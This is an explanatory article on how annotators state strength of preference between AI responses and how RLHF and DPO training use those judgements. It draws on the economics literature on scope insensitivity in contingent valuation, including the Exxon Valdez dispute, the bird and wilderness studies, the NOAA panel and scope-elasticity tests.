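# Scope insensitivity and other distortions in how strongly people say they prefer one AI response to another

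## How annotators report strength of preference and how models learn from it

Companies train AI language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgements. An annotator is paid to read two responses to the same request and report which is better. Annotators often also report how much better it is, by picking a grade such as "slightly better" or "much better", by rating each response, or by naming a sum of money. Developers can use this stated strength of preference to steer training towards the improvements that matter most.

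Learning from stated strength of preference only works if it follows the real difference between the responses. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes one comparison where the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one, and another where one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly every annotator would pick the same winner in each comparison. But the medical difference matters far more, perhaps hundreds of times more if one counts the harm that bad advice can do, and the annotators' stated strengths may not differ by nearly as much.

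### How annotators report a preference

The simplest format is a forced choice between A and B. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used it to train systems that write long research reports. They recruited 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, had at least three of them compare each pair of reports, and used the majority vote as the label. The team had already kept only the best two reports for each question, so many of the gaps were probably small, but the labels don't show how small. A report that won by two votes to one got the same label as one that won unanimously. Some teams let annotators decline to choose. The protocol in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has labels for A, for B, for a tie, and for pairs where both responses are bad or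 nobody can judge.

Graded choice also records how strongly an annotator prefers one response. Some of the best-documented data of this kind comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators, who chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't call a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), which describes the preceding dataset, explains that this was meant to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look closely at minor differences. Other scales have fewer grades. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws on a dataset with two, clear and slight, and the 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could choose "much better" or "slightly better"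 for either response, or "about the same". Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of an online course on training from human feedback that the number of grades and the presence of a tie option both change the data. Without a tie option, an annotator who sees no difference still has to report a slight one.

Annotators can also rate each response separately, and a developer can then subtract one rating from the other. Apple (2025) trained the reward model for its Apple Intelligence features on both comparisons and grades of single responses. Ratings and comparisons aren't interchangeable, because a five-point scale is too coarse to capture some preferences. The HelpSteer2 annotators gave both kinds of judgement on the same pairs, and in 45.5% of the cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one of them.

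A slider lets annotators give finer ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The underlying numbers were hidden so that people wouldn't anchor on them. In the remaining format, the annotator says how much money it would be worth to get the better response instead of the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements.

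For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025 and recorded each person's preferences in several formats. Each participant talked to four models side by side, chose a favourite opening response, ranked the models, rated each conversation on a 0–100 slider, and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. The model with the highest slider score was also the one the participant would pay most for 72.3% of the time, but it matched the top model in their explicit ranking only 68.8% of the time. So changing the format alone changes which model comes first in a good share of individual cases.

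The averages are much more consistent. Compared with an off-the-shelf model, two of the other three scored 5.78 and 4.33 points higher on the slider, and their subscriptions drew sums $0.43 and $0.33 higher. The third scored 3.61 points lower and drew $0.22 less. Each difference works out to between six and eight cents per point, so the two formats evidently measure something in common. But they would agree just as well if people understated large differences in the same way on both, and Kirk and colleagues asked about whole models, where no comparison is as lopsided as one between a spelling error and a medical error.

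All of these formats were in use in 2025 and 2026, some far more than others. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons reduced to a winner and a loser, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Sliders and sums of money seem to be research tools for now. Outsiders can't be sure, because few developers publish both their human preference data and how they collected it.

### From judgements to a trained model

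The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three steps: developers collect preferences, train a reward model on them, and then train the language model against the reward model.

The first step yields a list of comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

In the second step, developers train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns a difference in scores into a probability of choice:

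P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices annotators made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice.

This formula does not include stated strength. The reward model learns how far apart to score two responses from how reliably annotators choose one kind of response over another. People choose less consistently when two things are close, so consistency carries some information about the gap.

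The formula becomes a poor measure of strength of preference when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 99 annotators in 100 prefer the response without the spelling error, and 999 in 1,000 prefer the one with the correct medical advice. The formula then puts the score differences at about 4.6 and 6.9, so the medical correction counts for only one and a half times as much as the spelling correction. Whitfill and Slocum raise this objection and add that real datasets usually contain a single comparison for each pair. The reward model therefore can't learn how often annotators prefer one response from that pair alone, and has to generalise from similar pairs.

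Disagreement among annotators is also an unreliable guide to how much better one response is than another. Apple found that its human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. Annotators can therefore split because a question is hard, even if one answer is much better. For example, annotators without medical training might split over two answers to a difficult medical question because they can't tell which one would hurt the patient, and the reward model would then score the answers as nearly equal.

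The third step trains the policy, which is the field's name for the language model that produces the responses. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model behind, so that the policy maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

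The distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities for different responses have shifted, and β sets how heavily that shift is penalised. The penalty is useful because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves far from its starting point may produce responses that score well but are bad.

The penalty is also why the size of a score difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum note that it amounts to a fixed limit on how far the policy may move. Under that limit, the policy does best by moving where the reward rises most. If the reward model overrates spelling relative to medicine, the policy will devote too much of its limited movement to spelling, even though the reward model picks the right winner in every comparison.

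*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses the policy itself to score responses instead of a separate reward model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the policy gives it to the probability the starting model gave it. Developers put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Kirk and colleagues trained one of their four models this way. DPO is simpler to run, but the sizes of the score differences still come only from annotators' choices.

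Trade-offs between prompts occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run and found that the overall loss fell while the loss on 27% of them rose above its starting value. This shows that training worsened the fit on some prompts in exchange for improving it on others, with no information from annotators about which trade-offs were worthwhile. A higher loss doesn't prove that the policy's answers to those prompts got worse.

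### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

Ordinal feedback records which response is better, while cardinal feedback also records by how much. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the difference with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B is better on the other two prompts by 0.2 units each. Model B therefore wins two of the three prompts, even though Model A is better by 99.6 units overall. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method limited to ordinal feedback is guaranteed to find the best model.

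Graded choices fall between the two. The grades have an order, but the step from "slightly better" to "better" may not be as large as the step from "better" to "much better". Developers who want numbers assign them, and NVIDIA codes the grades as 1, 2 and 3. In the example, the medical correction gets a 3 and the two small improvements get a 1 each, so A still wins by 3 to 2. With four small improvements, A loses by 3 to 4, although on the original figures it would take more than 500 of them to outweigh the medical correction. Three grades are better than none here, but they still understate the number of small improvements needed by a factor of more than 100.

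Many developers have been cautious about treating preference grades as quantities. In Anthropic's 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant, quoted in the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), annotators graded how strongly they preferred one response to another. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest grade and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight". Four years later, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly trained and tested its model only on the 291 pairs that participants had graded "much better". Both used the grade to filter for reliable labels. Other teams put the grade into the training loss, as a required margin between scores or as a weight on the comparison, so the accuracy of the grades matters much more.

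### What "scaling sensibly" could mean

Write d for the quality gap, the real difference in quality between two responses, measured in some way that doesn't depend on the annotator's stated strength. Write s for the stated strength. The response function f connects them:

s = f(d)

At a minimum, s should rise with d. An annotator for whom it does will grade the medical correction higher than the spelling correction, and a developer can at least rank the pairs by importance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a little evidence on this. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They favoured the same response in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better", and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better". With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. A preference that lasts three days may also only be a confident one, and one would expect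 annotators to be confident about an obvious spelling error even though it matters little.

A stronger requirement is that stated strength be proportional to the gap, f(d) = kd with k constant, so that twice the gap gets twice the stated strength. Developers need something close to this when a policy can't have every improvement at once and one large correction must be traded off against many small ones. A function can rise with d and still be far from proportional. If s grows with the logarithm of d, for example, each tenfold increase in the gap adds the same small amount to s. A scale that runs from 1 to 3 can't be proportional over any range of gaps wider than threefold, however careful the annotator is. Dollar amounts have no upper limit, and Whitfill and Slocum favour them because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. But a person who says $5 rather than $1 hasn't necessarily seen a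 gap five times as large.

Developers also pool judgements from thousands of people on thousands of prompts, so f should be the same function for every annotator and prompt. Differences between annotators are easier to remove than differences between prompts. If one person habitually names larger sums than another, dividing each person's figures by their own standard deviation puts them on a common scale, provided that both judged similar pairs. Across prompts, however, an annotator may grade each pair by the standards of its own request, and honestly rate both the better limerick and the better answer about a drug dose "much better", even though k is very different in the two cases.

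The HelpSteer3 data show how hard it is to detect such a shift. Judgements on general, scientific and programming prompts clustered around "better" in one direction or the other, while judgements on multilingual prompts clustered around no difference. The two groups of prompts had annotators from different contractors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractor for the first group may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgements, in which case f differs between the groups. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less to choose between the responses, in which case d differs. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the grades alone, so they would have to measure d separately.

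Economists have the longest record of testing a function like f, partly because d is easy to measure for a number of birds or an area of forest and difficult to measure for a pair of AI responses. They use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a good that has no market, such as the protection of a lake. A scope test varies the amount of the good and checks whether people's stated willingness to pay changes with it. Often it changes very little, which is called scope insensitivity. In one famous study, the number of birds to be saved rose a hundredfold and the average stated sum hardly changed. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether such results discredit the method or only particular surveys. They also disagree about how much a sensible person's valuation should rise, since the second thousand birds may reasonably be worth less to someone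 than the first. Whitfill and Slocum, who apply the method to AI responses, describe willingness-to-pay questions as validated by hundreds of studies, which is one side's reading of that record.

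## The lake, bird and wilderness experiments and the NOAA panel

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Some losses from a spill have an obvious price, such as the fish that fishermen fail to catch. But few people visited that stretch of coast, and many who would never go there still cared about the damage. Economists use the term passive-use value for the value people place on a resource they don't actively use. This value leaves almost no trace in behaviour, because nobody travels or buys anything on account of it, so contingent valuation was the only available way to estimate it.

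Later that year a federal appeals court upheld rules that let the government recover passive-use losses from polluters, as long as it could measure them reliably. The State of Alaska paid for a survey of the losses from the spill. Its designers describe it in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996). Interviewers told 1,043 people in person about a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort tankers through Prince William Sound, and asked whether they would vote for it at a one-time federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. The survey's estimates of passive-use damages ran as high as $2.8 billion, according to *Constructing markets* (Banzhaf, 2016), a history of the dispute.

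Exxon funded research meant to show that the method couldn't measure passive-use value at all, whereas a company in its position would normally have hired economists to produce a lower estimate. It settled the case in 1991, but the research was also relevant to the rules that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write, under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, for assessing the damage from future spills. Exxon's researchers presented their results at a conference in Washington in April 1992. The economist Paul Portney called the debate that followed "spirited (and occasionally mean-spirited)".

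Many of the people who produced the evidence had ties to one side of the dispute. Exxon paid for the bird and wilderness studies. The most detailed reanalyses of those studies are in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* by Carson (1997), who had helped design Alaska's survey. Banzhaf worked alongside three of the bird study's authors at the time. These ties don't make anyone's numbers wrong, but the two sides often drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

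### The Ontario lakes

In 1984, before the spill, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman claimed that people ignore scope. He was speaking at a meeting that the US Environmental Protection Agency held to assess contingent valuation, and his comments appear in *Valuing Environmental Goods* (Cummings, Brookshire and Schulze, 1986). A short telephone survey had asked about paying extra tax to preserve fishing in one of three areas: the lakes of Muskoka, the lakes of Haliburton, or all of Ontario, of which the other two are small parts. Kahneman plotted the answers as three curves, which lay close together, and concluded that people would pay "almost as much for any one region as for all Ontario together". He thought they were expressing an ideological commitment and not an economic value, and he recommended using contingent valuation only for goods that people use themselves.

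Kahneman never published a statistical test of the difference. Carson estimated from the graph that people would pay about 50% more on average for all of Ontario than for Muskoka. Yet when Kahneman returned to the example in 1992, he described the sum for Ontario as "only slightly higher", and textbooks repeated this description as established fact.

A 50% rise is small for a move from one lake district to an entire province, though it is more than zero. Kahneman had therefore noticed a real effect, even if he overstated it. The survey barely described the lakes or how the tax would protect them, and someone asked a vague question about Muskoka may answer as if it were about lakes in general.

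### Three nested goods

The next experiment confused the debate more than it settled it. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, asked people by telephone about three goods, each meant to contain the next: environmental services, improved preparedness for disasters, and equipment and trained personnel for rescues. One group valued all three in that order, another valued the last two, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. The table gives the mean sums that Carson reproduces, with each group's answers in order from the top of its column.

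| Good | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78 people) | Group 3 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 | $151.60 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 | $74.65 | $122.64 |

The most striking result is in the bottom row, where people who heard of the rescue equipment first valued it at about $123, and people who had already valued two larger goods valued the same equipment at $14. This is the embedding effect, in which people value a good less as part of a larger set than on its own. Standard economic theory predicts an effect of this kind, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the answers are arbitrary.

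A household might pay at most $50 for a new park and, once it has that park, at most $20 for a second one just as good, partly because it has less money left and partly because it already has somewhere to walk the dog. Either park is therefore worth $50 to the household if the interviewer asks about it first and $20 if the interviewer asks about it second. These values are consistent, and the household would pay $70 for the two together. A scope test checks whether it says so. The household would fail if it valued one park at $50 and still said $50 when asked about both from the start.

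Carson sets this out for nested goods. Suppose that good C is part of B, and B is part of A. Write V₁ for a good's value when it comes first in the interview, V₂ when it comes second and V₃ when it comes third. If people want more of these goods as their income rises, and if the goods are substitutes for one another, then

V₃(C) ≤ V₂(C) ≤ V₁(C)

This is the sequence effect, and the bottom row of the table fits it. The scope test compares only values that came first:

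V₁(A) ≥ V₁(B) ≥ V₁(C)

The formulas allow equality because someone may get nothing from the additional part of a larger good. If people value the addition, the larger good must get a strictly higher sum, but neither formula specifies how much higher.

The relevant figures for scope are therefore the three at the top of their columns: $136, $152 and $123. The most inclusive good didn't get the highest value, and the differences between the means were not statistically significant. But Carson doubts that the people interviewed by telephone saw the goods as nested. Someone who heard "environmental services" had little reason to think it covered preparing for disasters. Carson also counts the fall from $152 to $123 as the result that theory predicts. That is generous, because a difference this size between two groups of fewer than 80 people could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence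 of a sequence effect but weak evidence about scope.

People used the word "embedding" for both things, which was part of the trouble. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, found two embedding effects in this one data set. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, separated three phenomena: the effect of valuing a larger good first, insensitivity to numerical quantity, and failures of the adding-up test, which compares the value of a whole with the values of its parts. Insensitivity to quantity is the relevant one when an annotator grades a large improvement no higher than a small one.

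### The birds

The bird study avoided the problem of vague categories by changing only a number. In *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (2010, a reprint of a 1992 monograph), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues examined how accurately surveys could measure losses like those from the Exxon Valdez. Shoppers in Atlanta malls filled in a questionnaire about what they would pay for a programme to stop migratory birds dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The mean amounts were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

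The bird experiment is the clearest case of scope insensitivity in the dispute, but its questionnaire had a flaw. It also described the birds as a share of the population, as "much less than 1%" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1%" for 20,000 and "about 2%" for 200,000. Someone who looked at the percentages could reasonably have concluded that all three programmes were tiny. On that reading, people responded to the percentages, which they found easier to grasp and which hardly changed between versions.

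Carson tried to show that the answers do respond to the number of birds. Because a few very large answers distort the means, he used averages that leave out the extreme 10% and fitted a line to the percentage of birds saved. The line starts at about $47 and rises by a statistically significant $8.50 for each percentage point. Going from almost none of the birds to 2% of them therefore adds about $17, or roughly a third, while the number of birds rises a hundredfold. Even the trimmed averages don't rise at every step, and Carson concedes that the study supports the critics, if one accepts evidence from a quick survey in a shopping mall.

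In a companion experiment on protecting coasts from oil spills, people were also not willing to pay more for the larger programme. However, in the questionnaire, that programme had a lower chance of preventing a large spill, so the result is weak evidence about scope insensitivity.

Two psychologists, David Schkade and John Payne, repeated the bird study with 87 people who reasoned aloud with an interviewer in the room. Many struggled to settle on a figure and looked for anything that might suggest one. The economist Robert Solow remarked that they sounded "a lot like Bob Solow in the grocery store". The number of birds had no significant effect on their figures.

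| Birds saved | Mall survey, mean | Think-aloud study, mean | Think-aloud study, median | Think-aloud mean without the two largest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $84 | $25 | $54 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $62 | $30 | $62 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $122 | $50 | $88 |

With about 29 people in each group, one answer of $1,000 or more can move a mean by over $30. Without the two largest answers, the means rise in the expected order. Carson also tested the full data specifically for a rise with the number of birds, using the logarithm of each answer to reduce the influence of the largest ones. The rise was just significant. On his fitted line, the typical sum roughly doubles between 2,000 and 200,000 birds.

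Carson chose these methods after the results were known, and dropping inconvenient answers can bias an analysis toward the result a researcher is looking for. But the medians in the table don't depend on the largest answers, and they also double. The safest conclusion is that Schkade and Payne's sample was too small to show that people ignored the number of birds, though if they did respond to it, they responded weakly.

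### The wilderness areas

Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and two colleagues asked what people would pay to protect wilderness areas in the Rocky Mountain states from commercial logging. They asked different groups about areas of different sizes: Selway Bitterroot (1.3 million acres), Bob Marshall (1.0 million) and Washakie (0.7 million). A test for any difference among the three sets of answers gave a p-value of 0.42, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 42% of the time. Diamond and colleagues took this as evidence that acreage made no difference.

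Their test did not account for the order of the areas by size. Theory predicts that willingness to pay rises with size, and a test only for a rise is more likely to detect one. Carson reports that he and the economist Nicholas Flores therefore fitted a line to the same answers. Willingness to pay rose by about $59 for each additional million acres, with a p-value of 0.01. They couldn't rule out that the line passed through zero, which would make payments proportional to acreage.

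So one team found no response to acreage in these data, and another found that the response might be fully proportional. The data are so noisy that, from Carson's figures, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from about $6 to about $112 per million acres. The three areas may also differ in scenery or fame, so even a reliable slope wouldn't isolate the effect of acreage.

In a better comparison from the same survey, one group valued Selway Bitterroot alone, with a mean of $28.54, and another valued all 57 wilderness areas together, with a mean of $78.90. Each group had nearly 300 people, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. Selway Bitterroot makes up about a tenth of the total acreage, so people offered 2.8 times as much money for roughly ten times as much land. They responded to scope, but it is harder to tell whether they responded enough, which is part of what Diamond and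 colleagues wanted to test with an adding-up comparison.

### The NOAA panel

NOAA had to decide how its new rules should treat these results, so in 1992 it appointed a panel of six led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) called embedding, their term for what economists now call scope insensitivity, perhaps the most important internal argument against contingent valuation.

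The panel gave two reasons for wanting people's answers to be consistent rather than taking the stated values as given. First, nobody yet knows how to reason about values without assuming some rationality, and damage awards would otherwise be arbitrary. Second, nobody can look up the true passive-use value of a bay and compare it with the survey. Without such an outside check, "some form of internal consistency is the least we would need" to believe that the answers correspond to anything.

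This second argument applies equally well to annotators. A developer rarely has an independent measure of the quality gap between two responses, so one of the few available checks is whether annotators state stronger preferences when the gap is known to be larger. If they don't, that is good evidence that their grades are inaccurate, although passing the check wouldn't prove that the grades are accurate.

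Arrow and colleagues accepted the defenders' point that the value of additional birds should decline, but not that it should drop abruptly to nothing when people had offered a substantial sum for the first 2,000. They also noted the flaw in the percentages and concluded only that the study raised serious questions about whether the answers were rational.

Critics argued that the sums hardly rose with the number of birds because people were paying for the "warm glow" of having done something praiseworthy, which feels much the same whether the deed saves 2,000 birds or 200,000. They pointed out that answers to open-ended questions resemble charitable donations, in that many people give nothing and those who give tend to give a sizeable round sum. Arrow and colleagues thought that the feeling might be genuine, and that people might even pay for it, but that a court shouldn't charge a polluter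 for it.

Carson and many other economists were unpersuaded, because they hold that a person's motive for paying doesn't matter as long as the person really would pay. This answers the objection about motives but not the one about scope. If people are paying for a warm glow, the survey measures how much they would pay for that feeling, and a court still doesn't know the value of the birds. But offering about the same amount regardless of the number of birds doesn't show that people are paying for a warm glow, because people who misunderstood the question could answer the same way.

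Arrow and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever designs a survey, at least until the government had built up some reliable reference cases. They listed five faults, any one of which would lead them to judge a survey's findings unreliable:

- a high rate of refusal to answer the survey or the valuation question
- "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult"
- respondents who don't understand the task
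- respondents who don't believe that the resource will fully recover
- yes or no votes that no follow-up question explains by reference to the programme's cost or value

They never defined "inadequate", and economists have argued about it ever since.

The NOAA panel still approved of the survey method, with conditions, a position Banzhaf sums up as "messy, but good enough for government work". It wanted interviews in person where possible, a yes-or-no vote on a stated tax instead of an open question about the most people would pay, and forceful reminders that they could spend their money on other things. When a design choice was in doubt, the panel preferred the option that gave lower estimates, because it believed people overstate what they will pay when the question is hypothetical. It rejected the extreme claim that such surveys contain no useful information, and concluded that a survey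 meeting its conditions could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process".

Carson and colleagues then ran what they describe as the first study to follow the guidelines and include a formal scope test. It concerned the toxic chemicals DDT and PCBs in the sea off Southern California. One group of 1,857 people considered a plan to speed up the recovery of four species by 45 years, and another group of 953 considered a plan to speed up the recovery of two species by 10 years. The second group was willing to pay significantly less. Because the number of species and the number of years changed together, the result doesn't show which of them people responded to. NOAA funded the study as part of a damage claim, so this was again research by a party to a dispute. But the samples were far larger than those in most of the critics' experiments, and Carson and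 colleagues didn't claim to have proved the method valid in general.

### One person or two

The California study was an external scope test: different people valued the large and the small amount. An internal test asks the same person about several amounts. It is cheaper, and people nearly always pass it. Kahneman argued in the 1980s that this was why economists hadn't noticed scope insensitivity. Someone who has just offered $50 for one lake can see that five lakes should get more, and will raise the sum whether or not either number means anything. Arrow and colleagues agreed, and refused to rely on questions about several sizes because such questions could make people's answers consistent without making them more realistic.

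Carson thinks this underrates internal tests, and he gives a good example from a study of Mono Lake in California, where people valued three successive rises in the water level. They offered a lot for the first rise, more for the second, and much less for the third, although the water kept rising and so did the apparent cost. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers, so people were evidently reading the descriptions and not just adding a few dollars each time. But this doesn't show that separate groups, each given only one water level, would have named the same sums.

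*Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) uses a design that falls between the two kinds of test. In two separate telephone interviews, 617 property owners in northern Wisconsin were asked about a smaller and a larger version of the same good. This allowed an external test on the first interview alone and a comparison of each person's answers across both. In the first interview, people offered an average of $107 to maintain water quality in one chain of lakes and $260 for all the lakes in two counties, which comfortably passes the external test. Although the average passed, only 41% of individuals offered more for all the lakes than for the chain.

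Some people whose offers didn't rise with the number of wolves had good reasons. The average offer was $42 for a population of 300 wolves and $40 for one of 800, which looks like a failed scope test. One person offered $500 for 300 wolves and only $100 for 800, explaining that so many wolves would cause trouble with the public and end badly for the wolves. Another person passed the test, offering $30 for 300 wolves and $75 for 800, but admitted to knowing almost nothing about them. Heberlein and colleagues concluded that a scope test alone can't show whether a survey is valid. They have a point about wolves, because more wolves may be worse, but it is harder to see how saving more birds from oil could be worse than saving fewer.

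Annotators usually grade many pairs, so comparing one annotator's grades across pairs is closer to an internal test than to an external one. Annotators probably feel less pressure to look consistent than people answering a survey about lakes, because a pair rarely shows a larger version of the improvement in the previous pair. But an annotator with three grades available may feel obliged to use all three, in which case a spread of grades is poor evidence that the annotator noticed how much the gaps between responses differ.

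### How many studies find a response

Diamond and Hausman wrote in 1994 that the only quantitative scope tests they knew of were those by Kahneman and by Exxon's researchers. Carson searched the literature and listed 31 studies since 1984 in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and their valuations differed significantly (p < 0.10). That threshold is lenient, but many of the studies had much lower p-values. In 19 of the 31, passive use was probably an important part of the value, which contradicts the idea that people respond to scope only for things they use themselves.

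He also offers indirect evidence that people don't name much the same sum for everything. Average survey values ranged from $0.65, for Florida anglers considering a larger permitted catch of one fish, to $5,000, for arthritis patients considering a treatment. In an analysis of 616 comparisons, survey values had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with values economists had inferred from behaviour. This rules out the crudest version of the critics' claim but is less informative about the version that matters here. A person can easily distinguish an arthritis treatment from a fishing rule and still fail to distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000.

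Carson's table lists only successes, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. He says that only a handful of studies fail, mostly because of small samples, poor design or hasty interviews. Some of the successes are only partial. In a study of Kentucky horse farms, people valued saving 75% of the farms more highly than saving all of them, perhaps because they didn't believe that saving them all was possible. A pilot survey on toxic chemicals in fish found no effect of scope until the researcher rewrote the questionnaire more clearly. Rewriting a confusing question is good practice, but if researchers keep rewriting until a survey finds an effect of scope and then publish the last version, the published record will make people look more sensitive to scope than they usually are.

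Heberlein and colleagues give a different count, which they attribute to Carson. Of 22 environmental studies, 16 found a response to scope, four did not and two had mixed results. They compare this record to a theory of gravity that fails for one rock in five.

The two lists share 18 studies. Heberlein and colleagues leave out 13 of Carson's, including non-environmental studies, such as one of hospital waiting times, and clearly environmental ones, such as one on spotted owls. They add four: the Ontario lakes study, Kahneman and Knetsch's study of nested goods, the Atlanta bird study and a more recent study of wetlands. They also score three of the shared studies differently. Carson counts the wilderness and think-aloud experiments as successes based on his reanalyses, while Heberlein and colleagues follow the original researchers' conclusions and count both as failures. Carson lists a study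 of Australian forests as a success, but Heberlein and colleagues list it as mixed.

The two lists together contain 35 different studies. If we use the stricter scoring where the lists disagree, 29 studies found a response to scope, four found none and two were mixed. These counts are rough, because nobody collected the failures as carefully as Carson collected the successes. Most surveys that test for a response seem to find one. But both lists count a study as a success if the larger amount received a significantly larger sum, and neither includes how much larger it was.

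## How much response to scope is enough

Members of the NOAA panel clarified the word "inadequate" in 1994, in comments on the government's proposed rules. They wrote that "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate", because they wanted to reject surveys whose estimates were "implausibly unresponsive to the scope of the insult". They called this a judgment call that depends on the case. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) complain in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* that researchers often overlook this clarification.

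The panel members objected to relying on statistical significance because the result "depends (foolishly) on the sample size". Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of $100, and they offer an average of $40 for a small wetland and $60 for a larger one. With 50 people in each group, chance would produce a gap of at least $20 about a third of the time, so the survey fails the test. Now suppose each group has 20,000 people, the second wetland is 100 times as large as the first, and people offer an average of $42.50 for it. Chance would produce a gap of at least $2.50 in only about one in 80 surveys, so this survey passes, even though making the wetland 100 times as large raised the average offer by only about 6%.

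### Scope elasticity

Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed judging the size of the response by its scope elasticity, the percentage change in stated value for a one percent change in amount. For two amounts Q₁ and Q₂ with stated values V₁ and V₂, one can calculate it as

E = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

An elasticity of 0 means no response and 1 means a proportional response. At 0.5, people offer twice as much for four times the amount.

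In the Atlanta bird study, the average payment rose from $80 to $88 for 100 times as many birds, so E = ln(1.10) / ln(100), or about 0.02. In the wilderness study, it rose from $28.54 for one area to $78.90 for about ten times the acreage, so E = ln(2.76) / ln(10), or about 0.44. At those rates, doubling the number of birds would raise the payment by a little over 1%, and doubling the acreage would raise it by 36%.

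Elasticity also clarifies the disputed reanalyses. Carson found a significant rise in the bird data after trimming the extreme answers, but his fitted line gives an elasticity of only about 0.07. In the think-aloud version, the medians doubled, which gives an elasticity of 0.15. So Carson may well be right that people noticed the number of birds, but their response was weak.

Economic theory is little help in deciding what the elasticity should be. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by the economists Amiran and Hagen that, under standard assumptions about preferences, the elasticity lies between 0 and 1 and can be arbitrarily close to 0. Whitehead simulated a range of plausible values. When willingness to pay rose in a straight line with the amount, 95% of the elasticities fell between 0.63 and 1.00.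 When it followed a quadratic curve, 95% fell between 0.18 and 0.97. The bird result is outside both ranges and the wilderness result is inside the second, but the ranges depend heavily on the assumed curve.

### The adding-up test

Peter Diamond, one of the economists behind the wilderness study, proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to choose a minimum elasticity. Suppose a river has two polluted stretches, and a researcher asks three groups to put a value on cleaning them. The first group values cleaning both stretches, and the second values cleaning only the upper one. The third is told that the government has already committed to cleaning the upper stretch, at a stated cost to them, and values the additional cleaning of the lower one.

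If the second group offers $60 on average and the third offers $25, the first group should offer about $85. The lower stretch can be worth much less than the upper one, because the third group's answer already reflects any decline in value. But if all three groups offer $60, the survey fails, because the parts add up to $120 while the whole is valued at only $60. If people name the same sum regardless of scope, the values of four parts will add up to four times the value of the whole.

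The test is expensive because it needs one more group of respondents than there are parts. It is also hard to explain, since respondents have to imagine that they have already received and paid for something. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake ..."*, notes that laboratory studies have had trouble getting values to add up even for ordinary market goods. A failure may therefore mean that people generally find it hard to value parts and wholes consistently, which would still be a problem for anyone who wants to use their answers as quantities.

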